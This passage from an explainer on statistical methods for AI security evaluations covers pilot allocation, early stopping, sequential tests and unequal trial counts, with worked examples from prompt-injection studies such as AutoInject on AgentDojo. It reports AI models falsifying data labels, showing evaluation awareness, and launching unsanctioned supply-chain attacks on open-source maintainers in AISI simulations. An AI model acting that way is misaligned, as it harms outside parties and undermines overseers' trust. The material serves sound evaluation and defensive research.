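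### A pilot with no events

The formula depends on the true success rates, which evaluators don't know, so they usually estimate them from a pilot, a small first stage with equal numbers of trials in each condition. If the pilot has 20 trials per condition, the filtered agent will have no successes 82% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns all 960 remaining trials to the unfiltered agent. With no further trials to correct the estimate, the filtered agent finishes with 0 successes in 20 trials and an upper bound of 13.9%.

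The procedure also biases the estimate downward. If the pilot includes one success, the filtered agent's estimated success rate is 5%, and it gets about 290 more trials, which bring the estimate down to around 1.3%. If the pilot has no successes, the estimate stays at 0%. Averaged over all pilots, the estimated rate is about 0.23%, less than a quarter of the true 1% (assuming that the unfiltered agent fails in half of its pilot trials).

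Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, propose a remedy that pools the pilot results. Their aim is to estimate a model's average score on a fixed set of tasks, with more runs for the tasks whose outcomes vary most. They replace each task's estimated variance with the average of p(1 − p) over a posterior distribution. After S successes in m pilot runs, this average is

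(ξκ + S)((1 − ξ)κ + m − S)/((κ + m)(κ + m + 1))

Here ξ is the average success rate across tasks, and κ is larger when the tasks are more alike. The method estimates both from the whole pilot and averages over their remaining uncertainty. The result is above zero even when a task has no successes.

For the email agent, a uniform prior corresponds to ξ = 50% and κ = 2. With pilot results of 0 of 20 and 10 of 20, the filtered agent gets 282 of the remaining 960 trials. Its total of 302 would be just enough to support a leak rate below 1% if no trial produced a leak. If other conditions had shown that low rates are common, the evaluators might use ξ = 5% and κ = 4 instead. The filtered agent would then get 149 further trials, for a total of 169, close to the 166 it would get under Neyman allocation with the true rates. Better variance estimates bring the evaluators closer to Neyman allocation,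 but that allocation gives few trials to a condition where successes are rare.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 107 combinations of six models and 18 groups of maths, science and coding tasks, using 1,024 recorded answers per task as the ground truth. They compared it with two simpler methods tuned with hindsight. The table shows how much each method reduced the variance of the average score, compared with giving every task the same number of runs.

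| Average runs per task | True rates known | Pilot rates at face value | Separate prior for each task | Pooled pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.3% | 5.7% | 10.4% | 12.8% |
| 16 | 60.1% | 7.4% | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| 32 | 60.5% | 8.1% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| 64 | 60.7% | 8.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |

Most of the improvement over taking pilot rates at face value comes from removing false zeros, which a separate prior for each task already does. Pooling adds another 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. The pooled method did worse than an equal split in only one combination, a maths test on which 96 of 100 tasks had success rates below 20% or above 80%. The loss was at most 2.4%, although knowing the true rates would have reduced the variance by about 23%. A short pilot could not rank such tasks reliably, and many attack tests have rates even closer to 0% or 100%.

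To avoid the bias described above, the method gives every task at least one new run after the pilot. It then combines the pilot average and the later average with weights fixed beforehand. With eight runs per task, for example, four belong to the pilot, which gets a weight of 0.48. Pooling all of a task's runs into one percentage would bring the bias back.

Waiting for the pilot to finish also takes time. With eight runs per task, the staged test took 34% longer than an equal split. Starting the later runs that were most likely to be needed early cut the delay to 11%, but adding enough runs to the equal split to roughly match the staged test's precision made it only 4% longer. With 16 or more runs per task, the staged test was faster for the same precision.

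### When adapting costs more than it gains

Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, derive an exact condition for when adaptive allocation beats an equal split. Let S be the sum of the standard deviations and V the sum of the variances. The possible gain is K · V − S², which is zero if all conditions are equally variable. Adapting pays only if this gain is at least as large as two costs, averaged over the trials after the pilot. One cost comes from errors in the pilot averages, which their estimator reuses. The other comes from choosing the wrong shares:

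Σ (σ_i − S · q_i)²/q_i

where q_i is the share of later trials that condition i receives. Because q_i is in the denominator, the cost grows without limit as a condition's share approaches zero. With true rates of 1% and 50%, the possible gain is 0.16. Giving the filtered agent 1% of the trials costs 0.88, more than five times as much. Any share below about 3.8% is worse than an equal split, even when the only goal is a small sum of variances.

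Their simulations show that a pilot that is too short can lead to larger errors than splitting the observations equally. With four options whose standard deviations were 1, 1, 1 and 5, and 500 observations in total, a pilot of eight observations made the total squared error 113% larger than an equal split did. A pilot of 12 reduced the error by 12%, and one of 28 reduced it by 32%, compared with a maximum possible reduction of 43%. With ten options that differed less, pilots of 50 to 70 observations did worse than an equal split, and one of 110 reduced the error by 6.6%.

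These pilot lengths don't apply to rare attacks. The simulated data followed a bell curve, so the estimated variance was never exactly zero. A pilot of a rare attack may record no successes, which gives an estimated variance of zero. For an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, a pilot needs 299 trials in that condition for a 95% chance of including at least one success.

Lin and colleagues include two protections against false zeros in a related method, which also tries to limit the use of inferior options. The first requires every option to have at least m₀ + α√t trials, rounded up, after t observations in total. With their settings of m₀ = 2 and α = 1, the minimum after 1,000 observations is 34, and a condition with a 1% success rate would still have a 71% chance of no successes in 34 trials. The second protection is more useful for security tests because it returns to equal shares whenever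 any option has an estimated standard deviation of zero. The filtered email agent would then keep getting half the trials until its first leak. A simpler solution is to give each rare condition the number of trials needed to support the claim about it, and allocate only the remaining trials adaptively.

### The steps in optstop

Evaluators can also use early results to stop testing a condition before it reaches its planned number of trials. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a tool for this that works with Inspect, its open-source framework for running evaluations. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents the tool as a way to stop using compute on estimates that are already precise. In optstop, scenarios are called items, conditions are called groupings and repeats are called epochs.

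Before the test, the evaluators choose one target width δ (delta) for single scenarios and another for the whole condition. They should also put the scenarios in random order, which Inspect does not do by default. If a file lists all the fake invoices before the meeting invitations, an early stop could leave the invitations untested.

At the scenario level, optstop updates a Beta distribution for the scenario's success rate after each repeat. Once the credible interval, 97% by default, is narrower than the target, optstop skips the scenario's remaining repeats. Narrowing the interval takes many repeats when each outcome is either a success or a failure. After ten repeats without a success, the interval is still about 25 percentage points wide.

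At the condition level, optstop periodically fits a hierarchical model to all the scenarios and computes a credible interval for their average success rate. The precision rule stops the condition when

θ_U − θ_L < δ

where θ_U and θ_L are the upper and lower limits. A δ of 0.05 means an estimate within about 2.5 points either way.

The stabilisation rule is a fallback for intervals that narrow too slowly. It fits a straight line through the latest interval widths (15 by default) and stops the condition if the line is almost flat and the widths show no sign of starting to fall faster. The final interval can still be wide, so stopping under this rule doesn't mean the estimate is precise. If neither rule applies, the condition runs to its planned number of trials.

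The tool applies stricter stopping rules when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with δ, and requires the line in the stabilisation rule to be five times flatter. With a δ of 0.05, the actual width must fall below one percentage point. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, this takes about 25 times as many independent trials as it would without the multiplier.

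Evaluators can try the rules without risk by running optstop in shadow mode, which lets the full test run and records when it would have stopped each condition and why. They can also apply optstop to finished tests.

### The nine-cell validation

Pilditch validated the tool in shadow mode on nine cells, one for each combination of three kinds of score and low, middle or high performance. Each cell had 200 items with 10 repeats each, or 2,000 planned trials (1,980 in one cell, where two items failed to load). The yes-or-no cells used public maths, science and general knowledge tests, and the others used ratings of written answers. The target width was 5 points.

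Every cell stopped early, saving between 57% and 97% of its trials. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most, on a scale of 0 to 100. Part of the saving came from planning more trials than were needed. For the yes-or-no cells, random samples of the same reduced size, with no stopping rule, also came within 1.7 points of the full result. The advantage of optstop is that evaluators don't need to know that size beforehand.

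None of the nine cells had a success rate below 1%. The lowest, GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard maths problems, was at about 5%, so the extra caution for low rates never applied. That cell stopped after 318 trials, and its estimate differed from the full run's by 0.6 percentage points. An error of that size matters little at 5%, but it is larger than the entire leak rate of an agent that leaks in 0.5% of attacks. The test of whether shortened and full runs agreed also treated differences of up to 2 points as negligible, which would make a leak rate of 2% equivalent to no leaks.

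Narrow intervals can also miss the true rate. In a separate simulation of the yes-or-no model, without early stopping, 94% credible intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was between 10% and 90%, and 78% of the time when it was 5% or 95%. They never contained a true rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

Most of the gap between 94% and 80% probably arises because the interval estimates the average rate for the items tested, while the simulation compared it with the rate for the whole population of items. With the simulation's settings, differences between items and noise from the ten repeats contribute equally to the error. An interval that accounts for only the noise is therefore too narrow by a factor of √2, which by itself would lower coverage to about 82%. The gap would be larger if the attack scenarios differed more from one another.

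### Low rates and the fivefold caution

Pilditch tested the extra caution separately on synthetic yes-or-no data, again with 200 items and 10 repeats. At the lowest level, nominally 1%, the actual success rate in the data was 0.65%. Without the extra caution, the test stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the factor of five, it ran for 910 trials and gave an estimate of 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials but improved accuracy little further.

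This experiment applied the extra caution whenever the estimate was below 10%, while the released version does so only below 1%. In the experiment's own example, the estimate after 120 trials was 2.7%, between the two thresholds. If the released version checks the model's estimate and not the raw share of successes, it would have stopped the test there, just as it would without the extra caution, and at least 80 of the 200 scenarios would never have been run.

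The same thing can happen with no successes. In the simpler Beta model with a uniform prior, the narrowest 97% credible interval after 68 trials without a success runs from 0% to just under 5%, which satisfies the precision rule. The estimated rate is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, which is too high for the extra caution to apply. The model in optstop is different, but its default prior is also centred on 50%, which pulls early estimates of rare rates upwards.

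The extra caution may therefore not apply to an agent with a true leak rate of 2%. In the Beta example, such an agent has a 25% chance of getting through 68 trials without a leak, which would end the test. More often, the test would run until three or four leaks had occurred. With 3 leaks in 170 trials, the exact 95% interval is 0.4% to 5.1%. For a company that receives 5,000 malicious emails a year, that is about 20 to 250 leaked contracts. The extra caution depends on the estimated rate, so it applies to this agent only if the early estimate is below the true rate and the test has not already stopped.

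The caution also applies only at the low end of the scale. Pilditch's reason is that capability tests are meant to find rare successes, while a rare failure by a model that nearly always succeeds matters less. In a security test, however, evaluators can code the same leak as a success or a failure. If a leak counts as a success, a filtered agent that leaks in 0.5% of attacks has a success rate of 0.5%, and optstop can apply the fivefold factor. If a blocked attack counts as a success, as in OpenAI's defender success rate, the agent's rate is 99.5%, and the test can stop about 25 times sooner.

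Evaluators who use optstop for attacks should therefore code the unwanted action as 1. They can also raise the 1% threshold, but this takes many trials. With the fivefold factor, a condition at 2% needs about 3,700 independent trials to satisfy the precision rule. Raising the threshold isn't enough for rates below 0.25%, because the yes-or-no model doesn't allow any scenario's rate to go lower, so a claim that an agent leaks in fewer than 0.1% of attacks must rest on the raw counts.

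### Stopping at a success or a good result

An evaluator may run an attack until it works once and then stop. This is a reasonable way to show that an attack is possible, but it gives a poor estimate of how often it succeeds. If the first success comes on trial N, the obvious estimate is 1/N, and its average over repeated studies is

−p · ln p/(1 − p)

If trials stop at the first success, on attempt N, and the success rate is estimated as 1/N, the estimate averages 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. This is nearly five times the true rate, because an occasional early success produces a very large estimate. Evaluators can instead continue to the r-th success, with r at least 2 and chosen beforehand. If N is now the total number of attempts, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate.

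Stopping a scenario's runs after several identical results causes a different error. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for Inspect, lists this practice as a common use of early stopping. Suppose evaluators plan ten runs per scenario but stop after three if none has succeeded. If every scenario has a true success rate of 10%, the average measured rate across scenarios will be about 4.9%, because 73% of the scenarios stop with an estimate of zero.

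Dividing all successes by all runs solves the problem only if the scenarios have equal rates. If attacks never succeed in half the scenarios and succeed 20% of the time in the other half, the true average is 10%. Dividing all successes by all runs gives about 13.6%, because the vulnerable scenarios get more runs, while averaging the scenario percentages gives 6.4%.

Stopping when the result looks good also raises the chance of a wrong decision. As shown earlier, an agent that leaks in 1% of trials has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. Extending the test to 473 trials after one leak raises that chance to 7.6%, and extending it again to 628 after a second leak raises it to 9.3%. With no limit on extensions, the agent would eventually pass. Comparisons between two conditions have the same problem. If evaluators test for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and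 stop as soon as they find one, they will report a false difference about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten batches.

### The Bayesian defence and the frequentist objection

Many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping doesn't matter. After x successes in n trials, the probability of the data is proportional to p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x), whether the evaluators fixed n in advance or decided to stop along the way. The stopping rule changes only a factor that doesn't involve p, so it doesn't affect the posterior. Pilditch cites this as a main reason for using Bayesian methods in optstop.

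Suppose an attack succeeds only on the last of 100 trials. If the evaluators had planned 100 trials, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.7%. If they had planned to stop at the first success, an observed rate this low or lower requires the first 99 trials to fail, and the bound is 3.0%. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian upper bound is 4.6% under either plan. Bayesians think the evaluators' plan for stopping should not change what we infer about the agent from the same 100 results.

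A frequentist wants to limit how often a procedure gives the wrong answer for an agent with a particular leak rate, and the posterior doesn't do that. Suppose evaluators with a uniform prior stop as soon as the probability that the rate is below 1% reaches 95%. They can stop after 298 trials with no leaks, 472 with one or 627 with two. Each number is one lower than in the repeated test above, and an agent with a rate of exactly 1% again passes about 9% of the time by the third check.

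Bayesians can reply that agents at exactly 1% are rare under the uniform prior, and that at least 95% of the agents that pass will have rates below 1%, however often the evaluators check the results. That is correct if the agents' rates follow the prior. But a developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it almost passes will submit many agents with rates close to the limit, and a regulator has reason to want a guarantee that holds for those agents too.

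Pilditch doesn't claim such a guarantee for optstop, whose rule controls the width of the interval, not how often it contains the true value. The Bayesian defence also requires a prior fixed before the data arrive. The condition-level model has one, but the scenario-level prior changes with the results. Pilditch argues that this prior's influence becomes negligible by the time a scenario's interval is narrow enough for trials to stop.

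### Sequential tests

Sequential tests allow evaluators to look at the results after every trial and still limit the error rates. Abraham Wald developed them in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. For the email agent, the evaluators choose an acceptable leak rate, say 0.1%, and an unacceptable one, say 1%. After n trials with x leaks, they compute how much more probable the results are at the acceptable rate:

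R = (0.001/0.01)^x · (0.999/0.99)^(n − x)

Each trial without a leak raises R by about 0.9%, and each leak divides it by ten. The agent passes when R reaches 20 and fails when R falls to 1/20. Otherwise, the test continues.

| Leaks so far | Passes after | Fails if they occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 trials | cannot fail |
| 1 | 587 trials | cannot fail |
| 2 | 842 trials | 179 trials |
| 3 | 1,098 trials | 435 trials |

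An agent with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the evaluators check the results. At that rate, the average value of R stays at 1 throughout the test, so R can reach 20 in at most one test out of 20. By the same argument, an agent with a true rate of 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of failing.

If no leaks occur, a sequential test that allows unlimited looks at the results needs 332 trials, 33 more than a fixed test. On average, the sequential test needs about 420 trials for an agent with a 0.1% leak rate and between 250 and 300 for one with a 1% rate. A fixed test that keeps both error rates below 5% needs about 600. An individual sequential test can take longer than that, so evaluators should decide in advance what to do if it reaches the budget limit.

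A sequential test doesn't depend on a prior, but a Bayesian would use the same ratio R to multiply the odds of the acceptable rate over the unacceptable one. Bayesians and frequentists can therefore use the same test and disagree only about how to describe the result. The evaluators have to choose the two rates before they start, because the 5% limits no longer hold if they choose them after seeing some results.

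When comparing two conditions, evaluators can decide in advance how many times to check the results and use a stricter significance threshold at each check. With five equal batches, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at every check keeps the overall chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5%. This suits agent tests, which usually run many trials in parallel and produce results in batches.

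All these limits assume independent trials, so evaluators who want to make a claim about new attacks can run each scenario once. To pass, the agent must then handle 332 different emails without a leak.

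## What unequal trial counts do to comparisons

Adaptive allocation, early stopping, tight budgets and crashed runs all leave some conditions with far more trials than others. The email test might end with 500 trials of the unfiltered agent and 20 of the filtered one. Each rate has a valid interval, but the smaller group limits how precisely the two rates can be compared.

### The variance of a difference

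To compare two conditions, evaluators subtract one observed rate from the other. If the two sets of trials are independent, the variances add:

variance of (p̂₁ − p̂₂) = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

They add even though the rates are subtracted, because an error in either rate shifts the difference. With a true rate of 50% in both conditions, the formula gives:

| Trials in the two conditions | Standard error of the difference |
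|---|---|
| 260 and 260 | 4.4 points |
| 500 and 20 | 11.4 points |
| 1,000 and 20 | 11.3 points |
| Unlimited and 20 | 11.2 points |
| 500 and 40 | 8.2 points |

The first two rows both total 520 trials. A split of 500 and 20 is only as informative as about 38 trials in each condition. Adding another 500 trials to the larger group barely reduces the standard error, while adding 20 to the smaller group reduces it by more than a quarter.

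### When an uneven split does little harm

Suppose instead that the filtered agent leaks in 2% of attacks and the unfiltered one in 50%. Twenty trials at 2% add about a thirteenth as much variance to the difference as 20 trials at 50% would. With 20 filtered and 500 unfiltered trials, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for an equal split. Neyman allocation gives few trials to a condition with a low rate because its outcomes vary less.

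This argument depends on the 2% rate being known, but 20 trials can't establish it. They will probably produce no leaks, and a true rate as high as 13.9% would still be possible. At that rate, the standard error of the difference would be 8.0 percentage points.

An uneven split of trials is easier to defend when the condition with the rare event gets more of them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave two OpenAI models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. The gap of about 36 points is much larger than its standard error of 4.8 points, nearly all of which comes from Sol's 100 runs. At its observed rate, Astra would have had an 84% chance of showing no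 falsification in only 100 runs.

The uneven split also suits a comparison of ratios. With a events in n₁ trials and b in n₂, the earlier formula for the standard error of the logarithm of a ratio becomes

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

The event counts are fairly close, at 17 for Astra and 36 for Sol, but Astra had a hundred times as many runs. Sol's rate is therefore about 210 times Astra's, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 360. Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often showed awareness of being evaluated and the testing lasted only three days.

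### Newcombe intervals and Fisher's exact test

If 250 of 500 attacks succeed without a filter and 0 of 20 succeed with it, the textbook 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 45.6 to 54.4 percentage points. The interval is this narrow because the formula assigns no variance to the observed zero, even though it comes from only 20 trials.

Robert Newcombe published a better method in 1998, which builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. Call their limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, and the observed difference d:

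lower limit = d − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper limit = d + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The true difference is smallest when the first rate is lower than measured and the second is higher, so the lower limit combines those two errors. The upper limit combines the opposite errors. In the email example, the Wilson intervals are 45.6% to 54.4% and 0% to 16.1%, and the Newcombe interval for the difference is 33.3 to 54.4 points. Its lower limit is 12 points below 45.6 because the filtered agent might leak in up to 16% of attacks.

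In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) use Newcombe intervals to study defences against prompt injection. They ran 156 attack episodes for every defence on each of two open models. A warning in the agent's instructions reduced the share of episodes in which the larger model obeyed the attacker from 86% to 55%, with an interval of about 21 to 40 points for the reduction. On the smaller model, the share fell only from 67% to 65%, and the interval extends about 10 points either side of that difference. The groups were the same size, so a smaller sample can't explain why the warning's effect is clear on one model and not on the other. These intervals treat the episodes as independent, although they come from just 13 task templates.

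Fisher's exact test does not use the bell curve at all. It takes the total number of successes as fixed and calculates how they would divide between the conditions if the condition made no difference. Suppose an old filter leaks in 25 of 500 trials and a new one in 0 of 20. If the filters are equally good, the chance that none of the 25 leaks falls among the new filter's 20 trials is

C(495, 20)/C(520, 20) = 37%

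The two-sided p-value also includes every other division that is no more likely than the observed one, which brings it to 0.62. The Newcombe interval runs from 7 points in favour of the new filter to 11 points against it. We can't tell from these data which filter is better, although a table would show 5% and 0%.

### Small conditions at the top and bottom of the table

Unequal counts also affect which conditions stand out. Suppose evaluators test ten kinds of injection, each with a true success rate of 5%. With 20 trials per kind, each has a 7.5% chance of three or more successes, an observed rate of at least 15%, and there is a 54% chance that at least one of the ten reaches that rate. On average, 3.6 of the ten show no successes. The results would often seem to include one dangerous attack and several harmless ones, although all ten are equally likely to succeed. With 200 trials per kind,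 the chance that any of them reaches 15% is below one in 100,000.

If five kinds have 200 trials each and the other five have 20 each, the highest of the ten observed rates comes from a 20-trial kind about 78% of the time, and the lowest about 89% of the time. An evaluator who investigates the worst result and worries less about the best will usually be responding to results from small samples.

Correcting for the number of comparisons prevents most of these false alarms. In Holm's method, which Aljumaily and colleagues also use, evaluators rank the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The chance of any false alarm among the ten is then at most 5%.

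The correction makes differences hardest to detect in conditions with few trials. If evaluators compare each kind of injection with a known success rate of 5%, the smallest p-value can pass the corrected threshold with 20 successes in 200 trials (10%), but with 20 trials it needs five successes (25%). A kind with a true success rate of 15% would reach the required count 98% of the time with 200 trials and 17% of the time with 20.

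### Pooled rates and reweighting

Evaluators often add up successes and trials across conditions to get one overall rate. That rate depends on how many trials each condition received, as in this invented test of two filters on plain and disguised injections:

| | Plain | Disguised | Pooled | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 520 (3.8%) | 26% |
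| New filter | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 82 of 400 (20.5%) | 20.5% |

The new filter has the lower observed rate on both kinds of injection, but its pooled rate is five times higher because half its trials used the difficult kind. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Reweighting removes the distortion. The evaluators choose a weight w for each condition, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate

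overall rate = Σ w_c · p̂_c, with variance Σ w_c² · p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c

The weight given to each type of attack should depend on the claim being made, not on the number of trials run. If 90% of real attacks are plain, the overall rates are 6.8% for the old filter and 4.9% for the new one. With equal weights, they are 26% and 20.5%.

With equal weights, the new filter now looks better by 5.5 points, but the evidence is weak because that difference has a standard error of 5.9 points. The old filter's rate alone has a standard error of 5.6 points, almost entirely from its 20 disguised trials. Reweighting corrects the mix of conditions, but it also amplifies the random error of any small condition given more weight.

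### AutoInject on 949 and 144 task pairs

*Learning to Inject* shows how much the mix of test cases can matter in a published comparison. It tests its attack generator, AutoInject, on pairs from AgentDojo, each made up of a user task and an injection task. The paper used all 949 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano, but only the 144 banking pairs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of the cost of model calls. Other experiments used 80 pairs for two small open models and 32 of the hardest pairs for a model trained to resist injections.

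In the main results, the attack success rate is 11.49% for GPT-5-nano (Wilson interval 9.6% to 13.7%) and 12.59% for Claude (8.1% to 18.9%). The Newcombe interval for the difference runs from about 4 points lower for Claude to 8 points higher. From these figures, the two models seem about equally vulnerable.

On the banking pairs, however, AutoInject succeeded against GPT-5-nano 36.57% of the time, which implies a rate of about 7% on the other 805 pairs. GPT-4.1-nano showed the same pattern, with 97.69% on banking and 47.97% overall. On the banking pairs, the gap between Claude and GPT-5-nano is about 24 points in Claude's favour, with a Newcombe interval of roughly 15 to 34. The service hosting Claude also added an extra guardrail, so this compares GPT-5-nano with Claude plus that guardrail.

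A matched subset like this makes the task mix equal, but it leaves out 85% of GPT-5-nano's pairs. It can't show how AutoInject would perform against Claude on travel, Slack or office tasks. Reweighting can't either, because there is no rate for AutoInject against Claude on those tasks.

#### Rates that are not whole counts

Claude's published rates also raise doubts about the number of pairs. With 144 pairs, every rate should be a multiple of 1/144, or about 0.69%, but none of the five nonzero attack success rates is.

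| Attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Published rate | Nearest count of 144 | Count that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.16% | 2 (1.39%) | 11 of 949 |
| Important Instructions | 3.37% | 5 (3.47%) | 32 of 949 |
| System Message | 1.05% | 2 (1.39%) | 10 of 949 |
| Tool Knowledge | 5.69% | 8 (5.56%) | 54 of 949 |
| AutoInject | 12.59% | 18 (12.50%) | 18 of 143 or 17 of 135 |

The first four attacks are fixed templates, and all four rates match whole counts out of 949. The six utility rates for the templates, meaning the share of user tasks the agent still completed, also match. A random percentage with two decimals would match a count out of 949 about one time in ten, so ten matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The template results for Claude therefore probably come from the full benchmark.

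AutoInject's attack success rate doesn't match any count out of 949. Of the totals up to 144, the number of banking pairs, only 135 matches both that rate and the utility rate of 98.52% (133 of 135). Nine banking pairs may have failed to run, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

The paper's appendix calculates every interval using 144 pairs. Direct and System Message have different rates but the same interval, 0.38% to 4.92%, which is the Wilson interval for 2 successes in 144. With 949 pairs, the upper limit for the two templates with no successes would be 0.40% rather than the published 2.60%.

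Differences in tasks may also affect the comparison between AutoInject and the best template. A rate of 12.59% on banking pairs and one of 5.69% on all pairs would differ partly because the tasks are different. The paper's McNemar's test for this comparison (p = 0.031) uses paired results, so the mismatch need not affect it.

#### Fifteen runs compared with three

The paper's test of whether attacks transfer to new tasks also has unequal numbers of runs. It compares AutoInject, which had 15 runs (five source tasks with three random seeds each), with RL-Hammer, an earlier attack generator that had three. The result of each run is the average success rate over eight task pairs.

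The paper uses the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the runs and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher. With only three runs of each method, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would have been 0.10, so no result could have been significant at the 5% level. With 15 AutoInject runs and three RL-Hammer runs, it is about 0.002. The extra AutoInject runs were therefore useful even though RL-Hammer had only three. But all 18 runs used the same eight pairs, so they provide little evidence about how the methods would compare on other tasks.

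### Conditions tested at different times

Trials added months later may not measure the same thing as the original trials. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its graders, datasets and policies change, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable. Its figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the original test was misconfigured.

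More trials can make a difference caused by scoring errors look more convincing. Suppose two agents both leak in 5% of attacks, but the first agent's scorer catches every leak and the second's catches only 80%. The observed rates will be about 5% and 4%. With 10,000 trials per agent, that difference is more than three standard errors, even though the agents leak equally often.

Changing the test environment can mean that later results are not comparable with earlier ones. AISI's Zero Energy range simulates a company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11 after an infrastructure fault cut another run short. The missing run makes little difference, since the one-sided lower bounds on their success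 rates are 77.9% and 76.2% respectively. A setup error matters more because it gave both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and AISI plans to remove that access in future versions. If a later model completes 8 of 12 runs, it could be weaker than the Astra models, or the test could be harder.

### Two sets of figures for AISI's supply-chain simulation

AISI's test of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks has produced two very different rates for the same model. In the test, the model gets a difficult cybersecurity challenge with a specified target, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Evaluators check whether the model attacks outside parties, for example by offering malicious code to the maintainer of an open-source project. Other language models simulate every tool response, so nothing reaches a real system.

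Gooding relays early results from OpenAI's September 3 system card. AISI announced its own report, by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), on September 28 in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The rate given to one decimal place in the table comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

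| Reported by | Scenarios and instructions | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gooding | Internet access not addressed | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| Gooding | Internet access explicitly prohibited | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Help Net Security | Main test, standard instructions | 29.2% |
| Souly and colleagues | Ten selected scenarios, standard instructions | 26 of 50 (52.0%) |
| Souly and colleagues | Same ten, with everything unlisted declared out of scope | 4 of 49 (8.2%) |

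The 12.0% and 29.2% come from the same evaluation project but almost certainly not from the same set of runs. Between early testing and the published report, AISI gave the model that runs the simulation extra tools, more turns and instructions to correct mistakes that the tested model had noticed. The criterion may also have changed. The 29.2% is the share of runs that reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver a malicious payload, while Gooding doesn't specify in the summary which stage the 60 runs reached. The two rates therefore don't show that Astra's behaviour got worse during September, and pooling them would produce a rate that doesn't describe any one test.

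The denominator of the 29.2% is less certain. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, which would give 500 runs. It set aside the ten scenarios that had most often produced out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing, and used the other 90, or 450 runs, to measure behaviour across the full range. A rate of 29.2% could be 146 of 500 runs, but no whole number out of 450 rounds to it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% fits neither total. A few runs missing from the 450 would explain both rates, since 131 of 449 rounds to 29.2% and 28 of 447 rounds to 6.3%. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the ten scenarios were included.

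This uncertainty makes little difference to the comparison between Astra and Sol. With about 450 runs each, the gap of 22.9 points has a 95% interval of about 18 to 28 points if all runs are independent. If the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the interval would widen to about 12 to 34 points, which is still far from zero.

GPT-5.5's rate of 0% is harder to interpret because Souly and colleagues ran it on a smaller subset of scenarios, though they expect the result to be indicative. A model that attacked at Sol's rate of 6.3% would need 47 independent runs before its chance of showing no attacks fell below 5%. Even with that many runs, the comparison is fair only if the subset was about as likely to provoke attacks as the full set.

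#### Scenarios selected by their results

Picking scenarios for their high success rates can inflate the measured rate. If each of the 100 scenarios had a true success rate of 29%, the ten with the most successes after five runs each would show a rate of about 65% by chance alone. In new runs, their rate would fall back to 29%. Souly and colleagues avoided this by selecting their ten scenarios in early testing and reporting results from the revised simulator. But they chose those scenarios for Astra's behaviour, so using them to compare Astra with another model would be biased against Astra.

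This subset is better suited to comparing two sets of instructions for Astra. Clarifying the scope reduced runs with unsanctioned actions from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. That is a fall of 44 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval of 26 to 58. Both groups used the same ten scenarios and had nearly equal numbers of runs. The interval is calculated as if repeated runs were independent, so it is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

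#### Groups defined by what the model did

Groups can also end up with unequal trial counts when a rate covers only trials with a particular outcome. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed an earlier incident in simulation and measured how often models considered real-world harm in runs where they attacked. The rates ranged from 11% to 57%. Models that attacked more often had more runs in the denominator, and Claude Opus 5.5 had none because it never attacked.

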